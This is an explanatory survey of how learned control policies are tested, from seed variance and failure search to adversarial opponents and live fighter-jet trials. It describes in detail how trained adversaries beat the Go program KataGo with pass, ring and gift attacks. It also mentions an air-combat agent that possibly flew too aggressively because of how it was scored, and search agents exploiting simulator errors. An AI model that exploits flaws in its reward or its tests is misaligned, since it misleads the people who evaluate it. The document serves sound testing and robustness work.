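Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 policies with identical settings on each of 59 control tasks. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, 30 per cent of the runs with a widely used algorithm failed and the rest mostly succeeded, so the average describes neither group. At that failure rate, three training runs will all succeed about a third of the time, and five will all succeed about one time in six. It takes nine runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the runs, because a confidence interval for the average keeps shrinking as runs are added, while the differences between policies remain.

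Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, measured how quickly uncertainty about a method's average result falls as seeds are added. They trained 20 policies with each method on eight simulated tasks with safety limits. The 95 per cent interval was about ±90 per cent of the average with two seeds, ±40 per cent with three and ±22 per cent with five. With ten seeds, it ranged from about ±5 per cent on the easiest tasks to ±30 per cent on the hardest. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree and gave a narrow interval that the next 17 runs contradicted, so a narrow interval from three seeds is weak evidence that the average is accurate.

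McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five policies, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. The right number depends on the size of the difference that matters. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to calculate it for a comparison of two algorithms. In BVR Sim, wider training was 13 points better on the F-16. If policies from one recipe typically differ by 10 points, the standard calculation requires about ten seeds for each recipe to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 13 points, and about 63 seeds for a difference of 5 points. The calculation assumes roughly bell-shaped results, but only about a third of Tanaka and Mahmood's results were compatible with that assumption, so a careful tester would use more seeds.

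The number of environments limits a conclusion in the same way. Ondřej and colleagues tested on only one new set of addresses, so thousands more episodes there would not show how much the results vary from one renumbering to the next. If simulation time is limited, ten episodes in each of 100 hidden networks will usually give a better estimate of performance on the next network than 1,000 episodes in one.

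## Searching for failures that averages hide

A policy can have an excellent average score and still lose every time to an opponent who knows its weakness. Suppose the missile-evading agent survives every engagement except those in one small corner of its operating envelope, and that this corner makes up a fraction f of the scenarios a tester might draw. The chance that n random tests include at least one failure is

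1 − (1 − f)^n

If an agent fails in 0.1 per cent of engagements, 300 tests have about a 26 per cent chance of including a failure, so roughly three out of four testers who ran that many would record a perfect score. Raising the chance to 95 per cent takes about 3,000 tests. An enemy who has found where the agent fails can launch every missile from there, and the survival rate then drops from 99.9 per cent to zero.

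Every copy of the policy also has the same weakness. Human pilots have different habits, so a trick that beats one may not work on the next. In a study for the Pentagon, *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly all at once.

### What designed experiments miss

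Military testers usually cannot run thousands of trials, so they use designed experiments. They choose a few conditions spread across the envelope, fit a curve to the results, and use it to predict what happens in between. If the agent survives 89, 91, 93 and 95 per cent of launches from 10, 20, 30 and 40 kilometres, the curve predicts 92 per cent at 25 kilometres.

The prediction assumes that performance changes smoothly between the test points. The performance of learned systems often doesn't, which is why the Department of Defense warns that standard test designs make them look too predictable. For example, the agent might lose every engagement that starts between 26 and 26.5 kilometres, perhaps because it switches there from one learned manoeuvre to another. None of the four test distances falls in that band, so the fitted curve would not show these losses.

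Sparrow and colleagues likewise conclude that traditional designs cannot guarantee adequate coverage of an autonomous system's possible states. They add that random sampling is also problematic because nobody knows how often each situation will arise in use. They recommend searching efficiently for problem areas but caution that this may not be enough.

Designed experiments are still an efficient way to estimate broad trends, such as whether a late warning reduces survival more than a heavier aircraft does. Their results can also help testers choose where to begin a search for failures, and a failure at one of the experiment's chosen points counts as much as one found by searching.

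Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) point out in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that the obvious way to search for failures, testing near the cases with the lowest return, works badly for a well-trained agent because its return is high almost everywhere. In a standard pole-balancing task, every successful run earns the same reward, so the return doesn't show which runs came close to failing.

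Their method starts with the tasks judged hardest in advance, such as balancing a pole that is already moving fast, then places each new test in the largest gap between earlier ones. For the missile-evading agent, a tester might begin with short launch distances and late warnings. On simulated benchmark tasks, the method reduced the testing needed by more than half compared with random tests. Lin and colleagues found that some failures form solid blocks, while others are isolated points. Judging difficulty in advance helps find the blocks, but only even spacing helps find the isolated points, and it still takes some luck.

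### Adaptive stress testing

Lin and colleagues choose only how an episode starts. Adaptive stress testing also controls what happens during the episode, by letting a second learning agent choose the simulator's chance events. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method in full. It could be applied to the missile-evading agent.

1. The tester defines the failure, here a missile hit, and a miss distance d, which is how close the missile came.
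2. The tester gives every disturbance a probability. Disturbances might include gusts of wind, sensor errors and false missile warnings.
3. At each step, the searching agent picks the disturbances, the frozen policy responds, and the simulator moves on. The searching agent receives log p as its reward, where p is the probability of the disturbances it picked.
4. If the missile hits, the searching agent receives a large bonus. If the aircraft survives, it receives −d, so a near miss earns more than a wide one.
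5. After thousands of episodes, the search returns the episode with the highest total reward.

The logarithms steer the search towards likely failures. The sum of the logs of the probabilities is the log of their product, which is the probability of the whole sequence. Suppose one false warning with a probability of 1 in 100 would bring the aircraft down, and so would three gusts with a probability of 1 in 20 each. The searching agent loses 4.6 points for the false warning and 9.0 for the gusts, so it chooses the false warning. Without the logarithms, the search would probably return an implausible storm that no aircraft could survive.

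Lee and colleagues tried the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. Random simulation with the same computing time found none. In several cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds between the system's advice and the pilot's response, so one pilot began to climb while below the other aircraft.

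With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, all three aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and instructions to follow the same climb rate. The developers already knew of this problem, which is good evidence that the method finds real weaknesses.

The researchers had only a compiled copy of ACAS X and could not see its internal state. They controlled the simulation by choosing seeds for its random number generator, and could replay any failure by entering the same seeds. A defence contractor could likewise supply a policy only as compiled code. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the same method to ships, with disturbances such as weather and sensor noise.

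Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) name two weaknesses of the method in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*. It needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario, and its search can settle on one failure and miss a more likely one. They also argue that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the probability of any other. This is true of each individual failure if the search found the most likely one, but many less likely failures can together pose a greater danger.

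Weighting by probability makes sense for wind and sensor noise, but less so for an enemy, who may choose a manoeuvre because it is rare. To test against an enemy, a tester can drop the probabilities and train an opponent to win.

### The Go program that lost to weak opponents

The best-known example of this approach is *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), which describes attacks on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It can also search ahead before each move, and it plays better the more positions it examines. At 4,096 positions per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

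The researchers froze KataGo and trained an opponent, the adversary, against it. The adversary started with random play and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It could run that network on any position but could not see its parameters. The adversary first played early versions of KataGo, because a beginner would lose every game against the full program, and moved to a stronger version each time it won often enough. Later, the researchers also let KataGo search further ahead.

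The first adversary was trained with 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo did not search ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the training against the repaired version of KataGo and got a different attack. The new adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured it. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and 95.7 per cent when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Even when the original KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary won 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computing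 as training KataGo.

The adversary played Go poorly and lost to human amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring of stones. A tester who looked only at the program's confidence would have had almost no warning.

One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the ring attack by studying the games. He then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. The trained adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, but people later used the ring attack to beat both. Keeping a policy secret therefore gives some protection, though an enemy could practise on a similar policy or a captured drone and then adapt.

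### The attempts to repair it

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. This worked against the old adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version that examined just 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games against the same version examining 4,096 positions per move.

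Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs more thoroughly. The first was the developer's method, with more training on positions from known attacks. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and a new adversary then learned to beat KataGo. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, in case KataGo's type of neural network caused the weakness. The table shows how new or retrained adversaries did against each.

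| Repaired program | Attack | Positions per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on known attacks, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on known attacks, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Same method with more attacks added, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
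| New type of network | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rules then forbid it to take one back. The attack involves no ring, so training on rings gave no protection.

The repairs did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research group FAR.AI, reports that the new ring attack won only 27 per cent of games against the December 2023 version when that version examined 65,536 positions per move. The separately trained adversary in the fifth row won four games in five when its opponent examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent of games when it examined 4,096. However, training that adversary took less than 5 per cent as much computing as training its opponent.

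Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing. In the arms race between adversaries and defender, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. Replaying an old attack against a repaired policy is therefore a weak test. The tester has to train a new opponent against it, and should budget for this before the first failure turns up.

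Testing against strong opponents is not enough either. KataGo had beaten strong programs and been in public use for years before anyone found the ring attack, and the opponent that exposed it could not beat an amateur. In air combat, the equivalent might be an enemy who flies badly by normal standards but leads the policy into a turn it can't recover from.

It is uncertain how far the result applies to weapons. Wang and colleagues picked Go because they expected KataGo to be unusually hard to exploit, but they acknowledge that Go programs might instead be unusually vulnerable. Their adversary also trained in the real game, whereas an enemy air force would have to train in a simulator, and the exploit it found might not work in the air. The test is still worth running because a tester can do it entirely in simulation.

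Testers can also search for failures without training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a faster method that does this by looking for situations in which a policy does badly.

### Checking that a failure is real

An agent that searches for failures can exploit the simulator's errors, just as a policy can, and find a failure that could never happen in real flight. Testers therefore need to reproduce each failure in a more accurate simulator before they report it.

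The natural first step is to replay the failure exactly, by feeding the saved starting state and every disturbance into the better simulator. If the aircraft is hit again, the failure is probably not an artefact of the simpler simulator. If it survives, a similar failure may still exist under slightly different conditions, because the two flights drift apart and a gust that was fatal at second 12 may now arrive when it does no harm.

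In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) work backwards from a failure recorded in a less accurate simulator to check whether it can also happen in an accurate one. They start the accurate simulator ten steps before the end of the recorded failure, where little can go differently, and train the searching agent to cause a failure from there. Each time it succeeds, they move the start four steps earlier, until the agent can produce the whole failure from the beginning. If five starting points in a row give no failure, they reject the recorded failure as an artefact of the less accurate simulator. Many artefacts should be rejected early, while the runs are still short and take little computing time.

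They tested this on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian at a crossing. In one case, where the simpler simulator left out the detailed sensor model, searching directly in the accurate simulator took 135,000 steps to find a collision. The backward method took 6,330 steps in the accurate simulator and 100,000 in the simpler one. All five case studies ended in a collision, so they are good evidence of the savings but not of how reliably the method rejects artefacts.

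A search that starts from failures in the simpler simulator may never reach those that occur only in the accurate one, such as failures caused by a sensor that the simpler simulator leaves out. It therefore makes sense to keep part of the budget for searching the accurate simulator directly.

A learned model can reduce the computation further. *DreamTest* (2026) uses one to predict how episodes would unfold, ranks the starting conditions by how likely they are to end in failure, and runs the highest-ranked ones in the real simulator. The predictions only need to rank the conditions roughly correctly. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) corrects such a model with test results as they come in, though a poor initial model can slow this down.

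Failures from earlier test tasks can also help. *Demo2Test* (2025) reuses them when testing a new task. A tester who has recorded how one missile-evading policy fails could try those failure cases first on its successor, or on the same policy in another aircraft. However, old failures bias the search towards familiar weaknesses. For example, a list of ring attacks on KataGo would not have included the gift attack.

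### What a search can and cannot prove

A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. Lee and colleagues found no near collision in 82 of their 100 two-aircraft encounters, and write that they cannot tell whether none was possible or their search missed one. In the Go arms race, three of the intermediate defenders looked fairly robust because the adversaries trained against them did badly. The ninth adversary then beat all three, so the earlier adversaries had missed weaknesses that were there.

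Testers can check the search by planting a flaw. They might alter a copy of the policy so that it ignores missiles from one narrow direction, and see whether the search finds this within its budget. If it doesn't, finding no failures in the real policy is very little evidence that there are none.

A failure rate can't be estimated from the failures a search finds, because the search looks for them on purpose. Lee and colleagues found near collisions in 18 per cent of the encounters they searched. By comparison, a later prototype had them at a rate of about 1.7 in 10,000 across almost six million randomly generated encounters. Estimating the rate requires random tests drawn from the conditions expected in use, and even that estimate does not hold against an enemy who chooses the conditions.

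Developers may object that the tester's opponent is unrealistic, and sometimes they are right. Some of the near collisions in the ACAS X study happened only because pilots manoeuvred hard against the system's advice, which real pilots rarely do. The tester should limit the opponent to what a real aircraft can do and what a real enemy would know. But developers should not dismiss an opponent because it plays oddly or clumsily, since opponents that played this way defeated KataGo.

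A comparison with another system can show whether a failure was avoidable. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and rewarded the search for making ACAS X fail while TCAS succeeded. They found 28 such near collisions from 2,700 starting situations. When they reversed the roles, they found 39. For the missile-evading agent, the comparison could be the simple script that turns away from the missile. If the script survives an engagement that the policy loses, the developer has little basis for calling the scenario impossible to survive.

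### Reporting the results

Testers should report search results beside the average score without combining the two. Adding a thousand deliberately chosen failures to a random sample would produce a number that describes neither group. A report on policy 4.2 might include the following, with invented figures.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 3,000 random engagements across the envelope | 94% survived |
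| Search over wind and sensor errors, 200,000 simulated engagements | Seven kinds of failure: four confirmed at higher fidelity, two rejected, one unresolved |
| 500 new engagements in the worst confirmed condition | 31% survived |
| Opponent trained against the frozen policy, with 5% of the policy's training compute | Policy survived 12% |
| New opponent trained after the repair, with the same budget | Policy survived 58% |

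The 500 new engagements are included because a search picks out the worst results, and some of those are due to bad luck. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026) shows the same effect in reverse, with agents based on language models. One way of organising an agent seemed to beat the baseline by 3.75 percentage points on the tasks used for discovery, but the advantage was zero on separate tasks kept for confirmation.

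The report should state how many engagements the search used, because finding no failure in 1,000 engagements is much weaker evidence than finding none in a million. It should also state what access the opponent had to the policy, since an opponent that can query the network can find failures more easily than one that can only watch the agent fly. The tester should hand over the recordings and random seeds of every confirmed failure, so that the developer can reproduce it and others can check whether a later repair removed the weakness or only that one way of triggering it.

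## From simulation to live trials

All the tests described so far run in simulation, including Koren and colleagues' backward method, which reproduces failures in an accurate simulator. A policy that passes them has flown only in software. In a real aircraft, an engagement takes minutes to set up, and a mistake can kill the crew. Testers therefore move a policy towards live use in steps, each of which replaces a simulated part of the environment with the real one.

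### The steps

For the missile-evading agent, the steps might look like this.

| Step | What it adds | What it still leaves out | What should stop the policy from moving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast simulator | Millions of engagements, including rare ones | Flight control software, real delays, most sensor faults | Survival below the claimed rate in any condition, in engagements that played no part in choosing the policy |
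| High-fidelity simulator | A detailed aircraft model, sensor errors, pilots who watch or fly | The real computer and its data links | A larger drop in survival than the tester allowed in advance, or a confirmed failure without a repair |
| Hardware in the loop | The real flight computer, running at real speed | Wind, vibration, the real response of the airframe | Late commands, or different actions from the desktop version on the same inputs |
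| Live aircraft, simulated threat | Real aerodynamics and delays | Detecting a real threat | Flights outside the range that the simulator predicted, or a safety pilot taking over |
| Live sensors and targets | Real noise, lost tracks and false alarms | A real missile, and an enemy who adapts | Unexplained lost tracks, or results that hold only for easy targets |

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the computer that will fly in the aircraft to a simulator, which feeds it artificial sensor data and carries out its commands. The missile-evading agent has 50 milliseconds for each action, but a flight computer busy with other tasks may sometimes take 70. A desktop simulator that waits for the policy's answer would never reveal the missed deadline.

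Replacing one part at a time makes failures easier to explain. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a small unmanned interceptor whose first flights with a learned policy went badly. The moving target aircraft was hard to keep in the camera's view, so a miss could mean that the policy flew poorly or that the interceptor had not seen the target properly. Flights against virtual targets, whose positions came from software, removed the second explanation. After six engagements with a stationary virtual target and eight with a moving one, the researchers concluded that the control policy had transferred. They also note that in earlier flight tests the policy received data 10 to 20 times a second, although it had trained on data arriving 40 to 50 times a second. A hardware-in-the-loop test that included the data link would probably have revealed this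 mismatch on the ground.

*Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a similar arrangement indoors. A real quadcopter chased an opponent that existed only on a ground computer, so the two could not collide. The policy came from simulation without fine-tuning, but a motion capture system measured the quadcopter's position 200 times a second, which no outdoor mission would offer. The paper calls the setup hardware in the loop, although the quadcopter was really flying. People use the term loosely, so a tester who reads it in a contractor's report should ask which parts were real.

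Survival alone is a poor stopping rule for live flights, because the aircraft can survive while flying quite differently from the simulation. It is better to compare each flight with a prediction. Before take-off, the tester runs the planned engagement 1,000 times in the simulator, varying the wind and delay, and notes the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of values for each quantity, such as turn rate or height lost. If the simulator is right, about five of 100 live engagements should fall outside the range for any one quantity. If 15 did, the tester would have reason to stop the trials, even if the aircraft had evaded every missile.

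Policies also have to return from higher-fidelity tests to lower-fidelity ones. Traditional systems can go through the test phases once, in order, but *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) argues that this no longer works for systems that learn. It adds that contractors, developmental testers and operational testers work at different levels of fidelity and have trouble combining their results. If each group keeps its own scenarios, nobody can tell whether a drop in performance from 90 to 80 per cent came from the better simulator or from harder engagements. Repeating a common set of engagements at every step would show which was responsible.

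### Validating a simulator for one use

The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) divides checking a simulator into three tasks. Verification establishes that the program does what its designers intended. Validation compares the simulator with the real system. Accreditation is an official decision that the simulator is acceptable for a specific purpose. Reusing an accredited simulator in an operational test requires a new accreditation for that purpose, though the earlier work usually shortens the process.

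The guidebook recommends a nine-step procedure from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which begins with a statement of intended use. For the missile-evading agent, the statement might be "to estimate how often policy 4.2 survives missile M1, in order to decide whether live flights can begin". The team then chooses what to measure, which factors are likely to affect it, how large a difference between simulation and reality it will accept, and how much data it needs to detect such a difference. It simulates, tests and corrects the model repeatedly until the model is good enough. The team then verifies the final version, compares it statistically with real data, and decides whether it is acceptable for the stated use.

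How much testers can learn from the comparison depends on what they measure. The Department of Defense advises against validating on overall mission success, which is very uncertain and hard to estimate from live tests, and prefers specific quantities that strongly affect it. For the agent, these could be the delay between a command and the aircraft's response, the speed lost in a hard turn, and the distance by which the missile misses. One flight gives hundreds of measurements of the first two but only a few survivals or losses.

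Even a careful comparison can miss an error in the simulator when there is little live data. Suppose the simulator predicts 86 per cent survival, the true rate is 76 per cent, and the tester has 40 live trials. A standard significance test at the 5 per cent level would miss this ten-point error about half the time. Finding no significant difference is therefore not evidence that the simulator is right. The tester should calculate a confidence interval for the difference and accept the simulator only if the whole interval lies within the limit set beforehand. The guidebook also treats significance tests as an aid to the decision, to be weighed with expert judgement and the remaining uncertainty.

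The referent, which is what the simulator is compared with, may itself be weak. Live data has the most authority, followed by other models and expert opinion. For an air combat simulator, engineers can fly the aircraft and measure its turns, but they can rarely fire the enemy's missile. The guidebook gives the unknown performance of a foreign weapon as an example of knowledge uncertainty, which more simulation runs cannot reduce. Analysts usually express this uncertainty as an interval. If intelligence puts the missile's maximum turn between 25 and 35 g, the tester should run the policy across that interval and report the worst result, because an average would require knowing how likely each value is.

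Reinforcement learning further complicates the intended use because a learned policy may fly in ways that do not appear in the pilots' recorded flights. The statement of use should therefore name the policy, and the team should check how many states in the policy's logs lie near states with real data. If policy 4.3 turns harder at low speed than 4.2 did, the old validation may not cover it, even though the simulator has not changed.

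### AlphaDogfight

The most complete public example of moving learned policies from simulation to live flight is a series of trials that began with the AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) organised the trials. Eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16s against each other at close range. The winning program, from Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to none in a simulator. Shield AI, which makes autonomy software, bought Heron in 2021, according to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*.

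*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes Lockheed Martin's runner-up agent in detail. Three policies each learned a different style of fighting, and a fourth learned to choose between them during the fight. This agent also beat a human opponent 5–0, a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course.

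The simulator used a detailed model of how an F-16 flies and accepted commands 50 times a second. The rest of the simulation was much less realistic. Agents received the opponent's exact position, speed and attitude, with no sensor noise. Instead of simulating bullets, the simulator counted damage whenever the opponent was inside a narrow cone ahead of the aircraft's nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. The damage per second rose steadily as the distance shrank. An aircraft also lost if it dropped below 1,000 feet.

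Nothing in the early simulations stopped an agent from overloading the airframe. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) quotes Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme at DARPA, as saying the simulations lacked rules on how "not to break the airplane". The Washington Times (2024) reports that the agent that won 5–0 had not learned the rules that keep pilots safe. The developers added structural limits before live flights began. This changed the task, so the 5–0 score is weak evidence of how well the later agents fought.

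### The X-62A in 2022 and 2023

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) moved the work from simulation to live flight. Johns Hopkins APL's *AI-Piloted Aviation* describes the programme's infrastructure, which included simulations without people, cockpit simulators, small unmanned aircraft and full-size fighters. The programme skipped the planned phase with small aircraft because the full-size X-62A was available. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) estimates that this saved a year or more. Having a safety pilot who could take over made it easier to justify skipping that phase.

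The X-62A's computers can make it handle like other aircraft, from a business jet to a drone. Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out AI* (2023) reports that even when engineers want to evaluate an F-16, they make the X-62A imitate a simulated one, to remove the quirks of an individual aircraft. On the ground, the X-62A serves as its own simulator, so engineers can check new software on the hardware that will run it in flight.

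Making the X-62A imitate a standard F-16 is sensible for an experiment, because if a policy flies differently from the simulation, researchers don't have to consider whether that particular airframe was out of trim. But it also removes some of the variation between aircraft that a policy would meet in a squadron. BVR Sim showed how much a mismatch between controller and aircraft can degrade performance. Because the X-62A's controller works to make the aircraft match a model, a good result on the X-62A is weaker evidence that the policy would fly an ordinary F-16 well.

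Agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counts 12 flights between 1 and 16 December, shared between ACE and a programme of its own. The ACE agents came from Shield AI, EpiSci, PhysicsAI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. They fought simulated opponents at close range with simulated weapons. AFRL's agents practised navigation and fought simulated opponents beyond visual range.

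DARPA reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which Hefron said were to be expected. DARPA did not say what differed or by how much. A tester would need those details to decide what to fix. If the aircraft rolled more slowly than predicted, the simulator needs improving, but if it rolled correctly at the wrong moment, the policy might need improving instead.

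In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a human pilot in another F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to head-on attacks. The safety pilots never had to switch the agent off during the dogfights.

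Officials withheld the win-loss record for national security reasons. Hefron said that gaps between simulated and real tests remained, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). The programme had made 21 test flights since December 2022, and the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in that time. The team could load new software just before take-off and switch between versions of an agent in the air. This speeds up development, but it means the flights did not all test the same policy.

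### The agent that closed too fast

Shield AI gives the most specific public account of a difference between simulation and flight. Its agents trained by reinforcement learning in millions of simulated dogfights a day, against a league of opponents that grew stronger as the agents did. They went through a high-fidelity simulator and hardware-in-the-loop tests before flying. In Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, a case study from June 2025, an engineer on the project says pilots found an agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot and suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance. The engineers added this constraint to the training, and later flights were more precise and safer.

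The case study doesn't explain why the agent flew that way, but the reward may have been the cause. In the AlphaDogfight simulator, an aircraft did more damage the closer it got, down to 500 feet, so an agent trained on similar scoring would get more reward by closing in. The only consequence of a simulated collision is whatever penalty the developers chose. If the reward was the cause, the agent would have flown too close even with perfect simulated physics. An experienced pilot noticed the problem, which comparing simulated and real turn rates would not have revealed.

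Shield AI also published the standards its agents had to meet before live flight. The agents had to win more than 90 per cent of fights they began with an advantage, and be shot down in fewer than 10 per cent of those they began on the defensive. Other measures covered smooth control, load on the airframe and the accuracy of gun attacks. In flight, the crew would break off an engagement below 10,000 feet or within 1,000 feet of another aircraft.

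Such numbers are useful because people can argue about them before the results come in. They are incomplete without the opponents and the number of fights, which the company leaves out. An agent that wins 19 of 20 fights scores 95 per cent, but an agent with a true win rate of 85 per cent would do at least that well about 18 per cent of the time.

### Have Remy

In 2025, Have Remy, a project of Lockheed Martin and the Air Force Test Pilot School, took up almost the same task as the missile-evading agent's. Lockheed Martin had already flown agents on an L-29 jet against a virtual opponent, with eight test cases per flight (Lockheed Martin, 2024). Those agents commanded heading, speed and altitude, while the Have Remy agent controlled the X-62A directly.

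According to Aerospace America, which interviewed several of the people involved, Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents and ran them through simplified missile scenarios with domain randomisation. The best moved on to more accurate simulators. In the last of these, students from the school sat in the cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they would later experience in the air. At least five agents reached the final phase, which consisted of about half a dozen flights in the autumn.

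On each flight, the crew took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and handed over control. The agent then responded to a simulated missile until the aircraft escaped, was hit or exceeded a safety limit. The missile warning was simulated too, so the flights didn't test detection, although Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) states that the AI detected the missile.

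The aircraft mostly did what pilots expected, such as weaving, or rolling upside down and pulling. Once, when it needed to turn left, the agent banked right and pushed the stick forward, whereas a pilot would have banked left and pulled back. The crew floated in their seats through a wide outside turn that ended in a dive.

Whether the manoeuvre shows a transfer problem depends on whether the agent had also done it in simulation. If it had, the manoeuvre is good evidence that behaviour carried over, however odd it looked. If the manoeuvre appeared only in flight, something about the real aircraft put the policy in situations it had not met in training. It is not clear from the interviews which happened. The manoeuvre might also be suitable for a drone but unacceptable with people on board, in which case the problem is the goal the agent was given.

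Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points, each a planned manoeuvre or engagement, and concludes that they demonstrated "robust sim-to-real transfer". The three interview participants agreed that the method had worked. They wanted to know whether agents trained in this way could cope with the move to a real aircraft. Avoiding every missile was not the aim, they explained, since escape was impossible in some scenarios.

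In that limited sense, the claim is plausible. The agents flew a real fighter close to its limits and mostly produced recognisable evasive manoeuvres. But "robust" suggests a small and consistent difference between simulation and flight, and the participants have published no figures for either. They have not released survival rates, results for individual agents, or the number of runs that ended at a safety limit. The team also developed algorithms to monitor how closely an agent reproduced its simulated performance. The output of these algorithms would be the most direct evidence of transfer, but it is not public either.

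It is equally unclear how much the agents changed between flights. Lockheed Martin says its engineers could recreate real behaviour in simulation and send updates to the aircraft within hours. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) points out that the company's account does not make clear whether the team repeated a cycle of training and flying or went through the stages once. If engineers repaired an agent after each flight, the later successes show that they could fix problems quickly, which is useful, but not that the agent transferred well from simulation the first time.

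### Live infrared data and a standard F-16

In all these flights, the agent got the threat's position from software. In April 2026, in a test called HAVE HEAT, the X-62A carried an infrared search and track pod, and an agent used the pod's live data to intercept another aircraft, according to Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports a total of eight flights and 27 intercepts of a T-38 training jet.

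This is an advance on earlier flights because a real infrared sensor can lose its target and measures direction much better than distance. But Lockheed Martin doesn't give the number of attempts, so the 27 intercepts could have come from 27 attempts or from 40. It also doesn't say how the agent behaved when the sensor lost the target, or whether the T-38 tried to escape.

In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying a converted F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The aircraft is one of a group modified under the VENOM programme. A kit connects the agent to the flight controls and sensors without changing the aircraft's core software, and an onboard pilot can switch between human and AI control. Search wrote in 2025 that the plan was to build the agent's observations from the aircraft's operational sensors.

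VENOM addresses the X-62A's weakness as evidence because VENOM's aircraft come from the ordinary fleet. Testers could fly the same frozen policy on several of them and measure how much its performance varies between aircraft. DARPA has so far published no such results. Its next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, will use the VENOM aircraft for fights beyond visual range with several aircraft at once.

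The record does not establish that all these agents learned by reinforcement.

| Trials | What was real | Reinforcement learning | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight runner-up, 2020 | The human pilot, in a simulator | Yes, according to Pope and colleagues | 5–0 against one pilot |
| Shield AI's agents in ACE, from 2022 | Aircraft, and later the opponent | Yes, according to Shield AI | Standards for flight, but no win rate |
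| Have Remy, 2025 | Aircraft | Likely from the training method, but not named | Over 100 test points, no pass rate |
| HAVE HEAT, 2026 | Aircraft, infrared sensor and target | Not stated | 27 intercepts, attempts not stated |
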